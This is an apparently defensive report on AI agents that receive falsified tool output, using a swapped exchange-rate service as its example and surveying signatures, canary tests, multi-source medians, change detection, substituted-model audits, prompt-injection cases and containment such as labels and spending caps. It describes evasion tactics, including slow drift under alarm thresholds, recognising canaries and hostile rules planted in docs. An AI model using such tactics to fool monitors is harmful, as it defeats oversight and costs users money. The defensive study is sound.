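If an intruder points RATES_URL at another machine, signed responses let get_rate reject that machine's answers, because it doesn't have the rate service's key. As with a pinned TLS key, this works only if the intruder can't replace the stored public key. Signed responses also limit an attacker who has seized the domain or diverted the traffic, who can then only withhold answers or replay ones that haven't expired. They are more convenient here than pinning the provider's TLS key, because a content delivery network can pass on signed rates without having the signing key. A notary proof also reveals a changed setting, since the company can see the wrong domain, but it doesn't detect an attacker who has seized the domain and has a valid certificate.

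Whether a signature exposes an altered record depends on when the publisher signs. If the rate service signs each response as it goes out, an intruder who edits one row of the table gets a valid signature on the altered rate of 1.1220. If whoever sets the rate signs it before it enters the database, a later edit breaks the signature. Signing before storage works well for documents, because authors can sign them on their own computers. For live rates, it mostly moves the problem to the machine that calculates them. The Synthetix oracle, for example, would have signed the wrong price for the won, because it had calculated that price itself. Author signatures would not have stopped ContextCrush either, because the attacker wrote the hostile rules and could have signed them.

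Signatures don't stop a dishonest operator who holds the key legitimately, such as a new owner. A thief with the key can do the same damage until the publisher revokes it. For that case, Figuera proposes a useful rule: judge a signature by when the log recorded it, not by the date the signer wrote. If a thief backdated a message, the log would still show when it was recorded. Anything the thief got into the log before the revocation would still pass.

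Supporters of signing reply that a false answer can be traced if it is signed. If get_rate returns 1.1220 over an ordinary connection, the company has only its own records, and the rate service can say that the company or the tool's host made the number up. If the rate service signed the answer, anyone can check it with the public key, and the service has to stand by the rate or admit that someone else used its key. An HMAC receipt would not convince outsiders in the same way, because anyone who can check it could also have produced it. If the publisher also keeps a log, investigators who know of one false rate can search the log for others and identify more victims, much as Cloudflare could search its saved scripts once Sansec had published the attackers' addresses.

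This reply seems right but limited. Signing should deter a bank or data company that has contracts to lose, but it probably won't deter a stranger who has bought a volunteer's rate service and plans to disappear. The signature identifies a key, not a person, so a dishonest operator can always claim that somebody stole the key. The company also has to find out that 1.1220 was wrong before it can blame anyone, and the signature doesn't help it do that.

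## The case for testing what the tool returns

Supporters of testing argue that a company can detect an altered record or a dishonest operator only by checking the tool's answers. Testing needs no cooperation from the rate service, and it can catch honest mistakes as well as attacks. The company runs these tests itself, separately from any checks the agent makes during a task.

Much of the evidence comes from a similar problem, model substitution. A company that sells access to language models through an API can secretly answer some requests with a cheaper model than the one it bills for. As in an upstream swap, the name and interface stay the same while the system behind them changes. Researchers have studied in some depth how to detect this.

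### Canary queries

A canary query is a test call whose correct answer the tester already knows. Suppose the source gives false answers to a fraction p of calls, chosen at random, and canaries look like ordinary calls. The chance that k independent canaries catch at least one false answer is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each canary has a 5 percent chance of returning a wrong answer, the chance that 60 canaries all come back correct is 0.95^60, or about 5 percent, so the company has about a 95 percent chance of detecting the swap. If an attacker has altered one of ten copies of a tool server, each canary has a 10 percent chance of returning a wrong answer, and 29 canaries give the same probability of detection. If that chance is 1 percent, the company needs 299 canaries.

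For small p, the number of canaries needed is roughly ln(1/δ)/p, where δ is the company's acceptable chance of missing the swap. Halving p doubles the number needed. Doubling the number of canaries at the same p cuts the chance of a miss from 5 percent to about 0.25 percent. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) found much the same relationship in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* when testing for a substitute model that answers only some requests.

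The company also needs a known answer, which is hard to get for a live exchange rate. It can ask for last Tuesday's closing rate and compare the reply with a stored copy, but an attacker who falsifies only today's rates will pass. It can also check today's rates against each other. If a euro costs 1.1000 dollars and a dollar costs 150 yen, a euro should cost 165 yen. This check would catch an attacker who changed only the euro-dollar rate to 1.1220, which implies 168.30 yen per euro, but not one who raised every euro rate by 2 percent.

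Honest sources also fail canaries occasionally, for example because a rate moved between two calls. If an honest source fails 1 percent of them, the chance of at least one failure in 60 is 45 percent. If the company raises an alarm only after three failures, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 2 percent, but the chance of catching an attacker who falsifies 5 percent of answers also falls, to about 70 percent. With 120 canaries and an alarm at four failures, the chance of a false alarm is 3 percent and the chance of catching the attacker is 93 percent.

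Zhang, Zhang and Qin use the same kind of count in their IRIS audit. They fix the number of test calls and the threshold before they contact the suspect service. A tester who instead keeps sending canaries until enough of them fail will eventually accuse an honest source.

These figures hold only if the attacker can't recognise a canary. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* how a dishonest seller of model access could compare incoming requests with known test questions and send only the matches to the genuine model. A canary for get_rate might stand out because it asks about last Tuesday, arrives every night at exactly 3:00 or comes from a monitoring company's account. If the attacker answers every canary correctly, the chance of detection is zero however many the company sends.

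The chance of detection is also zero if the attacker falsifies answers for only one customer and the canaries come from another. The company should send canaries through its own tool server and account, with the same currencies and timing as real requests. Even then, an attacker may need only one false answer, on the day of a large purchase. If one answer in 10,000 is false, 60 canaries have a 0.6 percent chance of catching a false one.

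### Comparing several sources

The company can do without known answers by asking several rate services the same question and taking the median, the middle value when the answers are in order. The median of 2f + 1 independent sources withstands f false ones, so three sources are enough to withstand one false source, and five are enough to withstand two.

The median can't lie outside the range of the honest answers. It has f values on each side, so if it were higher than every honest value, the median and the f values above it would all be false. That would require f + 1 false values, but the attacker controls only f. The same argument shows that the median can't be lower than every honest value.

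Suppose three services return 1.0998, 1.1000 and 1.1220. The median is 1.1000, while the average is 1.1073. A single false value can move the average as far as the attacker likes, as Synthetix found with the Korean won. With only two sources, the company can see that they disagree but not which one is wrong.

The services must be independent for the median to protect the company. Suppose each of three services has a 1 percent chance of returning a false rate on a given day. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least two return false rates is about 0.03 percent. If two of them buy their rates from the same wholesaler, which is wrong 1 percent of the time, the median is also wrong 1 percent of the time, as often as a single service would be.

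Shared suppliers can be hard to see from outside. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested three separately run services that resell access to well-known language models. On a set of medical exam questions, the resellers' versions of Google's Gemini-2.5-flash agreed with the official service in 49.57 to 49.65 percent of cases. On one question about a patient in labour, all three resellers gave the same wrong answer in all three runs while the official service was right every time, so a majority vote among the four would have chosen the wrong answer.

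The researchers could not establish the cause. The resellers may have shared a supplier or, as the researchers conjectured, each may have reduced the model's reasoning to save money. Either way, the errors were not independent. A company choosing rate services can ask each one where it gets its data and watch for services that round the same way, fail at the same time or make the same mistakes.

The company can't take the median of free text, and two legitimate installation guides may have almost no sentences in common. It can still compare specific facts in the guides, such as the names of the packages to install. The invented packages in the Context Hub test would have appeared in only one guide.

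### When only one source is authoritative

Some questions have only one authoritative source. For a customer's balance it is the bank, and for a company's official directors it is the country's company register. Another website may repeat the register's entry, but it would repeat a false entry too.

The company can still query the same source in different ways, such as through another network or from an account under a different name. This may expose diverted traffic or a false answer meant for one customer, but not an altered record that everyone sees.

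Comparing an answer with related facts can also limit how false it can be without being noticed. If a contract requires a particular central bank's official rate, market rates can't replace it, but an official rate 2 percent away from the market is worth questioning. For an important answer, the company can telephone the source, using a number it already had, not one the tool returned. If someone has altered the database, the call helps only if the staff check records kept separately from it.

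The company can also compare the source with its own past answers, which is often the only test it can run automatically.

### Watching one source for unusual changes

Change detection raises an alarm when a new answer differs too much from earlier ones. Suppose the euro's daily moves against the dollar follow a normal distribution around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percent. A 2 percent shift is four standard deviations, and genuine moves are larger than that on about one day in 16,000. They are larger than a 0.5 percent shift, which is one standard deviation, on about 32 percent of days.

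These figures make the 2 percent swap look easier to catch than it is, because the false shift comes on top of that day's honest move. If the euro really fell by 0.6 percent on the day of the swap, the company would see a rise of only about 1.4 percent. The table shows the results for different alarm thresholds, assuming 250 trading days a year:

| Alarm if the daily move exceeds | False alarms per year | Chance of catching a 2% shift | Chance of catching a 0.5% shift |
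|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 79 | 99.9% | 52% |
| 1.0% | 11 | 98% | 16% |
| 1.5% | 0.7 | 84% | 2% |
| 2.0% | 0.02 | 50% | 0.1% |

A threshold of 1.5 percent looks like a good compromise for one currency, but a company that watches 150 currencies with the same variability would get about two false alarms a week. Real exchange rates also have more extreme days than a normal distribution predicts, so the number of false alarms would be higher.

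Alarms are harder to interpret because attacks are rare. Suppose someone swaps the source on one day in 1,000. Over 10,000 days, the 1.5 percent threshold would catch about eight of the ten swaps and raise about 27 false alarms, so fewer than a quarter of the alarms would be real. If swaps are rarer than that, as they probably are for most tools, nearly every alarm will be false, and the staff may stop investigating them.

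The detector also has only one good chance to catch a sudden swap, because if 1.1220 passes on Monday, Tuesday's false rate will look normal next to it. Swaps are harder to detect when calls are further apart. The standard deviation of genuine changes in the rate grows with the square root of time and reaches 2 percent over 16 trading days, so an agent that looks up the euro once every few weeks can't tell a 2 percent swap from ordinary movement.

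An attacker can avoid the sudden jump by adding 0.05 percent a day. Each step is a tenth of the standard deviation of daily moves, but after 40 trading days the rate is 2 percent too high. Adding up the daily moves doesn't help much, since genuine moves over 40 days have a standard deviation of about 3.2 percent. Comparing the rate with a second source helps far more. If two services normally differ by about 0.02 percent, a 2 percent gap between them is obvious, even though neither rate looks strange on its own.

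People who monitor language models face the same trade-off. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. It compared log probabilities, which measure how likely a model considers a piece of text. Because the dates of real changes were unknown, the study reported a change only if its measure rose at least 12 standard deviations above its running average and also passed a fixed minimum. For get_rate, 12 standard deviations would be a daily move of 6 percent, so a detector this cautious would miss the 2 percent swap.

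Choosing better test questions can make a detector more sensitive without lowering the threshold. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for inputs where a model has two equally likely choices for its next word, because a slight change in the model can then change which word it picks. Their method costs about a thirtieth as much as existing ones. A company could test a document search similarly, using a query for which two documents rank almost equally. If the two swapped places, something must have changed the ranking, though legitimate new documents could do that too.

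A baseline of normal behaviour can also become useless when the system changes. Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, trained detectors to recognise compromised agents from the steps they took. The detectors were 92.7 percent accurate on the model used in training but only 49.2 percent accurate on others, about the same as guessing. Training a detector on all the models, and including the model's identity in its input, raised accuracy to 90.6 percent. The tampered tools in that experiment secretly copied data but returned normal results, so it provides little evidence about detecting false data. The results do suggest that a company monitoring its agent's behaviour should collect a new baseline when it changes models.

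### Honest updates that look like attacks

Change detection measures how unusual an answer is, but correct answers can also be very unusual. On 15 January 2015, the Swiss central bank stopped limiting the franc's value against the euro, and the franc rose by more than 10 percent that day. Any detector strict enough to catch a swapped source that changed the rate by 2 percent would have rejected the correct rate. When a country removes three zeros from its currency, the correct rate changes by a factor of 1,000.

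Documents have the same problem. A payment company may release a new software package and edit its guide to tell developers to install it. That legitimate edit would look just like Shmueli's false one. Comparing the old and new guides shows what changed, but not whether the company wanted the change.

An honest update differs from tampering in who made the change and whether they had the right to, so the company has to look for evidence outside the answer. Other sources would have shown the franc rising at the same time, and the central bank had announced its decision. For the payment guide, the company could check whether the new package belongs to the payment company's account.

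This takes time, and someone has to decide what the tool does meanwhile. If get_rate rejects every unusual rate, it stops working on the days when buyers most need a current one. If it keeps returning the last accepted rate, a buyer may pay far too much after a genuine change in the rate. An attacker could also wait for a day of real turmoil, when staff expect alarms and tend to dismiss them.

### What audits of substituted models found

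The best-known early audit method comes from Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*. A language model can answer the same question in many ways, so one unexpected answer proves little. The researchers instead compared two collections of answers, one from the service and one from a trusted copy of the model:

1. They sent the same 20 to 25 prompts to both, with an average of ten answers per prompt.
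2. They measured how similar two answers to a prompt were by counting the positions where the text matched.
3. They compared the similarity within each collection with the similarity between the two collections.
4. They flagged the service if the difference was larger than chance would plausibly produce.

In simulations, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 percent against compressed or watermarked models. The researchers then tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models, and flagged 11. Each audit cost less than a dollar. To limit false alarms, they flagged a service only if it differed from both of two honest reference versions with different numerical precision. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies. All of its services passed. The paper discloses his role and states that the company didn't see the results before publication.

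The same test can compare a service's answers with its own earlier ones, which suits a user without a trusted copy. But it then detects only changes made after the user collected the first answers, so a service that was already returning falsified data would pass.

Cai and colleagues tested how well such methods withstand a seller who tries to avoid detection. When they mixed answers from a compressed model with answers from the original, with 20 percent coming from the compressed model, the test's detection rate fell to about 5 percent, the same rate at which it flags honest services. Programs trained to recognise a model's writing style were right about half the time when telling compressed models from originals, no better than chance. Checking for identical answers didn't work either. With randomness in the models' word choice turned off, the output from several services never exactly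 matched the output from the researchers' own copies in 100 queries.

They concluded that no software-only method could reliably audit a determined adversary, and recommended attestation as the most robust alternative. That advice makes sense for model substitution, where the question is which model is running, but not for altered records.

The 2026 audits measure their own errors better. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested 24 services from the three resellers and found that 11 failed fingerprinting, which identifies a model by its replies to selected questions. They also built six services, three honest and three dishonest, so that they knew the right verdicts. Fingerprinting wrongly flagged honest services 3 percent of the time and missed dishonest ones 5 percent of the time. The test from Gao and colleagues wrongly flagged honest services 4.67 percent of the time and missed dishonest ones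 18.67 percent of the time.

Gemini-2.5-flash passed fingerprinting, which checks a model's identity, at all three resellers, but its accuracy on the medical questions was only about 37 percent, compared with 84 percent at the official service. The researchers recommend testing performance as well as identity, and repeating a few test questions every day or every few thousand requests, because passing once doesn't guarantee passing the next time.

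IRIS asks a service for random digits or coin tosses, because each model's answers are biased in a characteristic way. When a substitute model answered 30 percent of requests, the audit detected it 85 percent of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7 percent of cases. These figures cover only pairs of models that were different enough to qualify. IRIS also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model, because of real differences in compression and software, so a flag alone doesn't show that a provider is cheating.

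*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that allows for differences between honest providers, who choose how much randomness to use, whether to discourage repetition and whether to add their own instructions. The audit first adjusts for shifts that affect all the answers together, then counts the individual answers that the claimed model would be very unlikely to produce. The researchers set the alarm threshold by running the audit on 16 to 19 honest configurations.

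On 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 percent. When the researchers left the settings that discourage repetition out of the honest configurations, the audit flagged the model developer's own service 26.9 percent of the time. It also flagged one service in 79 percent of audits with short answers and 99 percent with long ones. That service openly adds its own instructions, but the audit detects only their effect on the text, not whether they were disclosed.

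When a cheaper model answered 10 percent of 200 requests, the audit detected the main substitutes 33 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the length of the answers. In long answers, it detected an older version of the same model, running on its developer's platform, only 7 percent of the time, even when that version answered a quarter of 400 requests. An adapted version of the test from Gao and colleagues, under the same strict calibration, detected none of the 10 percent substitutions.

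How an audit defines a false alarm affects how accurate the audit appears. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) counts a false positive only when the audit rejects the claimed model running in the reference configuration, so flagging an honest service with different settings doesn't count as an error. A company that tests rate services has to make the same kind of choice, such as whether a service that updates hourly has failed when it disagrees with one that updates every minute.

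These audits differ from tests of get_rate in two ways. Auditors of a public model can run their own unchanging copy for as long as they like, but nobody has a private copy of today's true exchange rate to check get_rate against. However, a rate is a single number, so the company can compare it directly with another source instead of collecting hundreds of answers.

The attackers also profit in different ways. A seller who substitutes a cheaper model saves a little on each request, so the fraud pays only if it affects many requests, which gives an auditor many chances to catch it. Someone who falsifies an exchange rate can make the whole profit on one large payment and return the true rate for all other calls.

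## The case for limiting what false tool output can do

Tests will probably miss an attacker who falsifies a single answer. Supporters of containment therefore assume that an agent will sometimes act on false data, and they design the agent to limit the damage. How much containment matters depends partly on whether agents notice false data themselves.

### Whether agents notice a false result

Sun, Min and colleagues studied silent tool errors, including those from a faulty calculator, in *Tools Fail* (2024). A calculator is a fairly easy case because a model can estimate the answer, but it has no similar way to estimate today's exchange rate.

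*When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, September 2026) presents a more detailed test called ToxicBench. Its agents answer questions about small tables of sales, stock or clinic data. A proxy between the agent and its tool runs the tool normally, then alters the result before the agent sees it. The table itself stays correct. If an agent asks which store had the highest revenue, the tool might return Store B with $450,000, and the proxy changes the store to Store A. The amount is still right, so checking whether it looks plausible doesn't help. Other alterations multiply a total, swap the treatment and control groups of an experiment, or supply an outdated description of a column.

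Tao and Yin ran 118 tasks with and without these alterations, using a GPT model in three agent frameworks, which are software kits for building agents:

| Framework | Success with correct results | Success with altered results | Adopted the false answer without checking or questioning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 99% | 67% | 38% |
| smolagents | 98% | 59% | 53% |
| AutoGen | 92% | 66% | 27% |

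The last column counts only the runs in which an altered result reached the agent, which were 74 to 86 percent of all runs. The drops in success of 26 to 39 percentage points therefore understate the effect of receiving a false result.

The choice of model also matters. On a smaller set of 34 numerical tasks, averaged over the same frameworks, GPT-5.4-mini fell from 99 to 49 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 99 to 78 percent. The single tables had 3 to 12 rows, fewer than most real databases have, so an agent could have checked most answers by reading the whole table.

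### Why trying again helps less after a swap

Tao and Yin then gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a second attempt at the 118 tasks, in three different ways:

| Method | Success with an altered result | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.89 | 16.9 s |
| Two separate attempts, keeping the second answer | 1.00 | 35.9 s |
| A second attempt told to verify the first answer | 0.90 | 33.6 s |
| The same, with a checklist of common errors | 0.97 | 39.8 s |

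Starting again did best but took about twice as long. Its lead over verification may come partly from the automatic scoring. When two people graded a separate set of 20 tasks by hand, they found that the verification method got all of them right, although its automatic score was only 80 percent.

The second attempt worked because the proxy altered only the first suitable result, so the agent could then return to the table and read correct data. A controlled test on 24 questions about public datasets showed that recovery depended on this access to correct data. Each run began with a wrong first answer, and the agent then either started again or reviewed its earlier work. With clean evidence, 48 of 48 retries and 47 of 48 reviews gave the right answer, but none of the 48 retries or 48 reviews did when the evidence was fully corrupted.

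In a further experiment, the proxy altered results throughout the task, each with a probability of 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent. Running the three two-attempt methods on 131 tasks at each probability gave 1,572 runs. An alteration reached the agent in 1,054 of them. In 101 of those, about a tenth, the agent carried out a fresh, relevant check after seeing the false result and still adopted the false answer.

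In 78 of the 101 runs, every relevant check also returned corrupted data, so the agents had no accurate result to ignore. The other 23 runs included at least one unaltered check, but the researchers could automatically match only one of these to the correct answer.

A lasting upstream swap resembles this repeated condition. Suppose each call to get_rate independently has a chance q of returning a false rate. The chance that two calls in a row are both false is

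q²

If one of ten copies of the tool server is altered, q is 0.1 and the chance is 1 in 100. But if an attacker controls the rate service itself, q is 1 and every retry returns 1.1220, so two matching answers could look like confirmation.

ToxicBench does not test swapped sources, because the tables stayed correct in every run and an agent could often reach the true rows through a different call. Tao and Yin write that the repeated condition does not represent "a compromised database". After a real swap, the rows would also be false, so an agent that recomputed its answer from them would get the false result again. For a tool with only one source, the controlled test with no clean evidence is probably a better guide than the 101 cases in 1,572 runs.

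None of the ToxicBench tasks offered an independent second source, so the benchmark can't show how well agents would use one. *Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from twelve models, tested on tasks with tool faults such as renamed fields, timeouts and conflicting sources. Every task remained solvable, for example by retrying, using another tool or cross-checking. The best model solved 51 percent overall. On tasks with conflicting sources, the models solved between 14 and 46 percent. Hints about the specific fault let models solve many of the tasks they had failed, while extra reasoning time helped less. The faults imitated accidents, not attacks, but the results are a good reason to compare sources in ordinary code rather than leave it to the model, especially as taking the median of several exchange rates needs only a few lines.

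### Financial advice from manipulated data

*Sell Me This Stock* (2026) tests agents whose data stays false for a whole conversation, which is closer to a lasting swap. Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDrift*, an earlier version of the study with seven models, describe the setup in detail. An agent advises ten clients in conversations of 23 turns each, using tools that return news headlines and market data on ten stocks. Each stock has a risk score r from 1, the safest, to 5. The researchers ran every conversation twice, once with correct data and once with manipulated data, in which the displayed score was

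r′ = 6 − r

Tesla's score therefore changed from 5 to 1, and Procter & Gamble's from 1 to 5. The researchers also made risky stocks look less volatile, added a high-risk fund with a false low-risk score, and placed misleading headlines above the real ones.

In the newer version, with eight models, the agents recommended products that didn't match the client's stated risk tolerance in 65 to 99 percent of the turns with manipulated data. No agent challenged the data in 1,840 such turns. When agents cited a risk score, they repeated the manipulated value 80 percent of the time. A standard quality score barely changed, because it measures the general relevance of recommendations, not their safety for the client.

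The figure of 65 to 99 percent overstates the manipulation's effect. In the earlier version, agents already made unsuitable recommendations in 46 to 78 percent of turns with correct data. They had only ten stocks to choose from, and one unsuitable stock on a shortlist was enough for a turn to count. The manipulation still worsened every model's score on a measure that gives more weight to riskier recommendations.

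Asking an agent to verify its own advice failed because the agent read the same manipulated data again. On one frontier model, a cross-check against the model's own knowledge of the stocks flagged tampering in 99 to 100 percent of turns, but the agent recommended the stocks anyway, and its recommendations were no more suitable overall. Similarly, in the Context Hub test, Sonnet sometimes warned about the fake package and still wrote it into the project. A check therefore has to be able to stop an action, because a warning in the model's context may not change what the agent does.

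Wu and colleagues point out that developers design agents to base their answers on tool data, so we should expect agents to lack scepticism. This seems a fair defence of the models, because an agent that relied on its training over its tools would reject real news whenever it was surprising. A model can learn in training that Tesla is riskier than Procter & Gamble, but not whether a euro costs 1.1000 or 1.1220 dollars today. Better scepticism would therefore help much less with get_rate than with stock risk.

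A source can also influence an agent by choosing what to put first, without stating anything false. Usman (2026) notes in *Adversarial Feeds Steer LLM Agent Decisions Against Their Defaults* that safety evaluations almost always test the model or the user's prompt in isolation and leave out the upstream program that ranks what the agent reads.

### Labels that follow data through a task

If agents can't reliably recognise false data, the system around them can at least limit the effects of outside data. Information-flow control, an old computer security technique, does this by labelling data and keeping the labels attached as a program uses it. In 2025, CaMeL and FIDES applied this technique to AI agents. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, classifies both as defences that track how untrusted data spreads.

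Suppose a buyer asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice for 100,000 euros from a dollar account. A system along the lines of CaMeL would handle this as follows:

1. A model reads only the buyer's request and writes a plan: get the rate, work out the amount in dollars, and pay the supplier's account on file.
2. The system calls get_rate and labels everything it returns as untrusted.
3. The system multiplies the rate by 100,000, and the result inherits the label.
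4. Before the payment, a program outside the model checks a policy. The recipient must come from the buyer or the company's supplier list, but the amount may depend on an exchange rate.
5. The program makes the payment or blocks it.

Suppose the swapped rate service adds a note with instructions to pay all open invoices to a new account. The plan contains no such step, and the note can't add one because the model wrote the plan before get_rate returned anything. Even if the new account number ended up in the recipient field, it would carry the untrusted label and the program would block the payment. The program doesn't have to recognise the note as an attack, so rewording the note doesn't help the attacker.

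*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system that checks each tool call just before it runs. The system labels all tool results, web pages and stored memories as untrusted, and any value derived from them inherits the label. It also turns the user's request into permissions, which can limit purpose, resources, budget and duration. Text written by the model can't extend these permissions.

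Li and colleagues tested PACE on eight security benchmarks with three families of models. In 79 comparisons of attack success rates, PACE had the lowest rate in 62 and tied for the lowest in 14. In a small test with attackers who adapted to the defence, none of 30 attempts to exceed the user's permissions succeeded. Agents using PACE completed at most three percentage points fewer tasks than an undefended agent. Most of the security gain came from checking a call's effects against the user's permissions, and less from tracking the path of the data.

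Li and colleagues' mathematical guarantee doesn't cover the version they tested, which can allow some calls that the path check would have blocked and can repair others without checking them again. The tested version's good results are therefore only experimental evidence.

Labels also give less protection when the user wants the agent to follow what it reads. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a user who tells an agent to follow a recipe has authorised the steps in it. By the same reasoning, a developer who tells an agent to follow a payment company's setup guide has authorised it to install the packages in the guide. The labels would mark a false package name as coming from an untrusted document, but they would mark every genuine package name the same way. The developer would need a separate rule, such as a list of approved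 packages.

### A false rate used for its proper purpose

Even a perfect labelling system can't correct a false exchange rate. Write L(v) for the label on a value v. The buyer supplied the 100,000 euros, so that number is trusted, but the rate is untrusted and anything calculated from it becomes untrusted too. This gives

L(100,000 × 1.1000) = L(100,000 × 1.1220) = untrusted

A policy that uses only labels must treat the two amounts the same. If it allows untrusted amounts, the agent pays $112,200 instead of $110,000. If it forbids them, the agent can't pay the invoice even when there is no attack. A policy could reject the larger amount by comparing it with some other figure, but the rejection would then depend on the comparison rather than the label.

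The definitions that Qu and colleagues propose lead to the same limit. They argue that a secure agent needs four properties:

- Tool Integrity means that a tool does only what it declares.
- Instruction Integrity means that every action goes back to an instruction from the real user.
- Data Flow Integrity means that data goes only where it is allowed to go.
- Judgment Integrity means that irrelevant material in the data can't change the agent's decisions.

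In their assessment, CaMeL fully provides the second and third but neither of the others. A scientific paper that praises itself could bias an agent that reviews papers, for instance, without causing any forbidden tool call. They define Judgment Integrity as

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

where q is the user's request, d the data, J the agent's decision, and δ any added material that wouldn't change a correct reasoner's answer. Self-praise in a paper is an example of such material, because it doesn't affect the quality of the research.

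A false rate falls outside this definition. Someone who reasoned perfectly from the rate of 1.1220 would get $112,200, so replacing the true rate does change the correct reasoner's answer. The other three properties also hold, because the get_rate program does what it declares, the buyer asked for the payment, and the rate goes into the calculation where it belongs. An agent could therefore have all four properties and still pay too much. This isn't a flaw if the definitions are meant to make an agent carry out its user's request faithfully, but a company shouldn't assume they ensure that the data is true.

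Labels remain useful because they identify the payments that depended on get_rate, so a company can put extra conditions on only those payments. Wang and colleagues draw a related distinction between data that influenced a decision and data that justifies it, and a label establishes only that the data influenced the decision.

### Permissions and spending limits

Narrow permissions limit what an agent can do, even when a tool gives it false data. An agent that only answers questions about exchange rates does not need access to payments. A coding assistant that looks up documentation may need to read the project's source code, but usually not the file of passwords that the ContextCrush researchers targeted. A company can restrict a payment agent to approved recipients and currencies and set a maximum amount.

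These limits should apply outside the model, so that nothing the model reads can change them. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of trading systems built on language models, likewise concludes that a model's alignment can't be the main defence for autonomous trading. It recommends capping how much each agent can trade and having a supervisor who can override agents during market shocks.

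A cap makes the possible loss predictable. If the agent may buy at most 100,000 euros a day, the company overpays by up to $2,200 a day at the false rate of 1.1220. If the company also rejects any rate more than 3 percent away from an independent one, an attacker who falsifies the rate further can cost it no more than about $3,300 a day.

The cap limits how fast the company loses money but not the total it can lose. If nobody notices the swap for a year of 250 trading days, a loss of $2,200 a day adds up to $550,000. Even with the cap, the company needs a way to find the swap eventually, such as an audit that compares past payments with rates from another source. The audit can be slow, which is an advantage over a test that has to catch a false rate before the payment goes out.

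A tight cap also blocks legitimate work. If the company occasionally needs to buy a million euros, the agent can't do it alone. That may be acceptable, because human review is most useful for large and unusual purchases.

### Confirmation before irreversible acts

Supporters of containment would let an agent look things up and prepare documents freely, but require confirmation before it pays money, deletes files or signs a contract. Someone can correct a draft quote the next day, but a bank transfer is harder to reverse. Synthetix recovered from its false exchange rate for the Korean won only because the owner of the trading bot agreed to reverse the trades.

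A human approver can easily spot some attacks, such as a request to pay an unknown account or to delete a project's files during a search for documentation. A false rate is much harder to spot. An approver who sees only "Pay $112,200 to the supplier" has no reason to refuse, because the supplier is right, the invoice is genuine and the amount is plausible. The benchmarks described above tested models, not people, so they don't show how often an approver would notice.

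The confirmation screen should therefore show the rate used to calculate the amount, the name of its source and a second rate from a different source. The approver then sees 1.1220 next to 1.1001, a gap of 2 percent. The second rate has to reach the screen without passing through the agent, since an agent that has accepted the false rate might omit the second one or explain away the difference. *Sell Me This Stock* ends with the same recommendation for financial advice, a check against a data source the agent can't influence.

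A program that can fetch the second rate can also do most of the confirming. It could pay automatically if the two rates differ by less than 0.5 percent and otherwise hold the payment for a person to confirm. An attacker who knows this limit can still shift the rate by just under 0.5 percent, which is worth up to $550 on this invoice. Wu and colleagues found the same weakness in a monitor that compared each displayed risk score with a reference score. The monitor caught the full attack every time. But when the researchers changed scores by no more than one point and left out the headlines, the attack went undetected and still shifted recommendations 61 percent as much as the full attack had. Misleading headlines alone also went undetected, because they contained no scores to compare.

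The company must also decide what the agent does when the second source doesn't respond. If the agent pays anyway, an attacker can disable the check by cutting off the second source. If the agent waits, an ordinary outage stops all payments. Waiting is safer for a transfer that can go out tomorrow, but not for a payment due within the hour.

Having agents withhold uncertain answers can reduce the number of tasks they complete. Tao and Yin tested a policy under which an agent declined to answer when two attempts gave different results. On 20 numerical tasks, no agent adopted a false answer without checking. But even with correct tool results, the agents completed only 65 percent of the tasks, compared with 90 to 95 percent under two policies that checked only some of the answers. The sample is small, and the test counted refusals as failures, although in a company a person could take over.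 Still, sending every disagreement to staff would create a lot of work even when there was no attack.

Some harm involves no action that a system could hold for confirmation. For example, if a buyer turns down a good purchase because of a false quote, the agent has only answered a question, so there is no payment to cap or block.

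## Who should vouch for the data behind a tool

Spending caps and confirmation screens leave most of the work, and any remaining losses, to the company that uses the tool. Some security specialists want the tool's publisher to share this burden. They count the rate service as part of the tool's supply chain, so the publisher would have to declare and check it. Others see the rate service as a separate business and hold the publisher no more responsible for it than a browser maker is for the websites people visit.

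### Supply chain or separate service

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common security risks, has published one for AI agents. According to *OWASP ASI04 Explained*, a summary by Zealynx, which sells security audits, that list treats a compromised data source as a supply-chain attack, just like a compromised tool or connector.

The main argument for this view is that the publisher already has the information. The publisher of get_rate chose the rate service and can name it in one line. If 500 companies each spend two hours finding out where the rates come from, that takes 1,000 hours in total, and companies that use a hosted get_rate may never find out. The publisher is also well placed to tell users about a change. Most websites would have had time to remove Polyfill.io after it was sold if somebody had been obliged to tell them about the sale.

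Supporters of the separate-service view reply that publishers often don't know where a tool's data comes from. A company that runs get_rate itself can set RATES_URL to any address, a web search tool may read millions of sites, and a database tool reads whatever database its user connects. Even a publisher who knows the source can't see inside the rate service's database, so users could put little trust in its promise that the rates are correct. Users also need different levels of accuracy, since a 2 percent error hardly matters in a holiday budget but does on a large invoice. The buyer knows how much an error would matter and can negotiate a contract with the rate service that covers accuracy, notice of changes and compensation.

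Contracts help less when the user doesn't have one with the data source. Someone who uses a hosted get_rate tool has at most an agreement with the host, and free data services commonly disclaim accuracy in their terms.

The two sides disagree more about verifying a source than about declaring it. Whoever sets the source's address can easily declare it, whether that is the publisher, a host or the company itself. Verifying the rates means paying for a second source, and the company with money at stake can usually best judge whether that is worthwhile.

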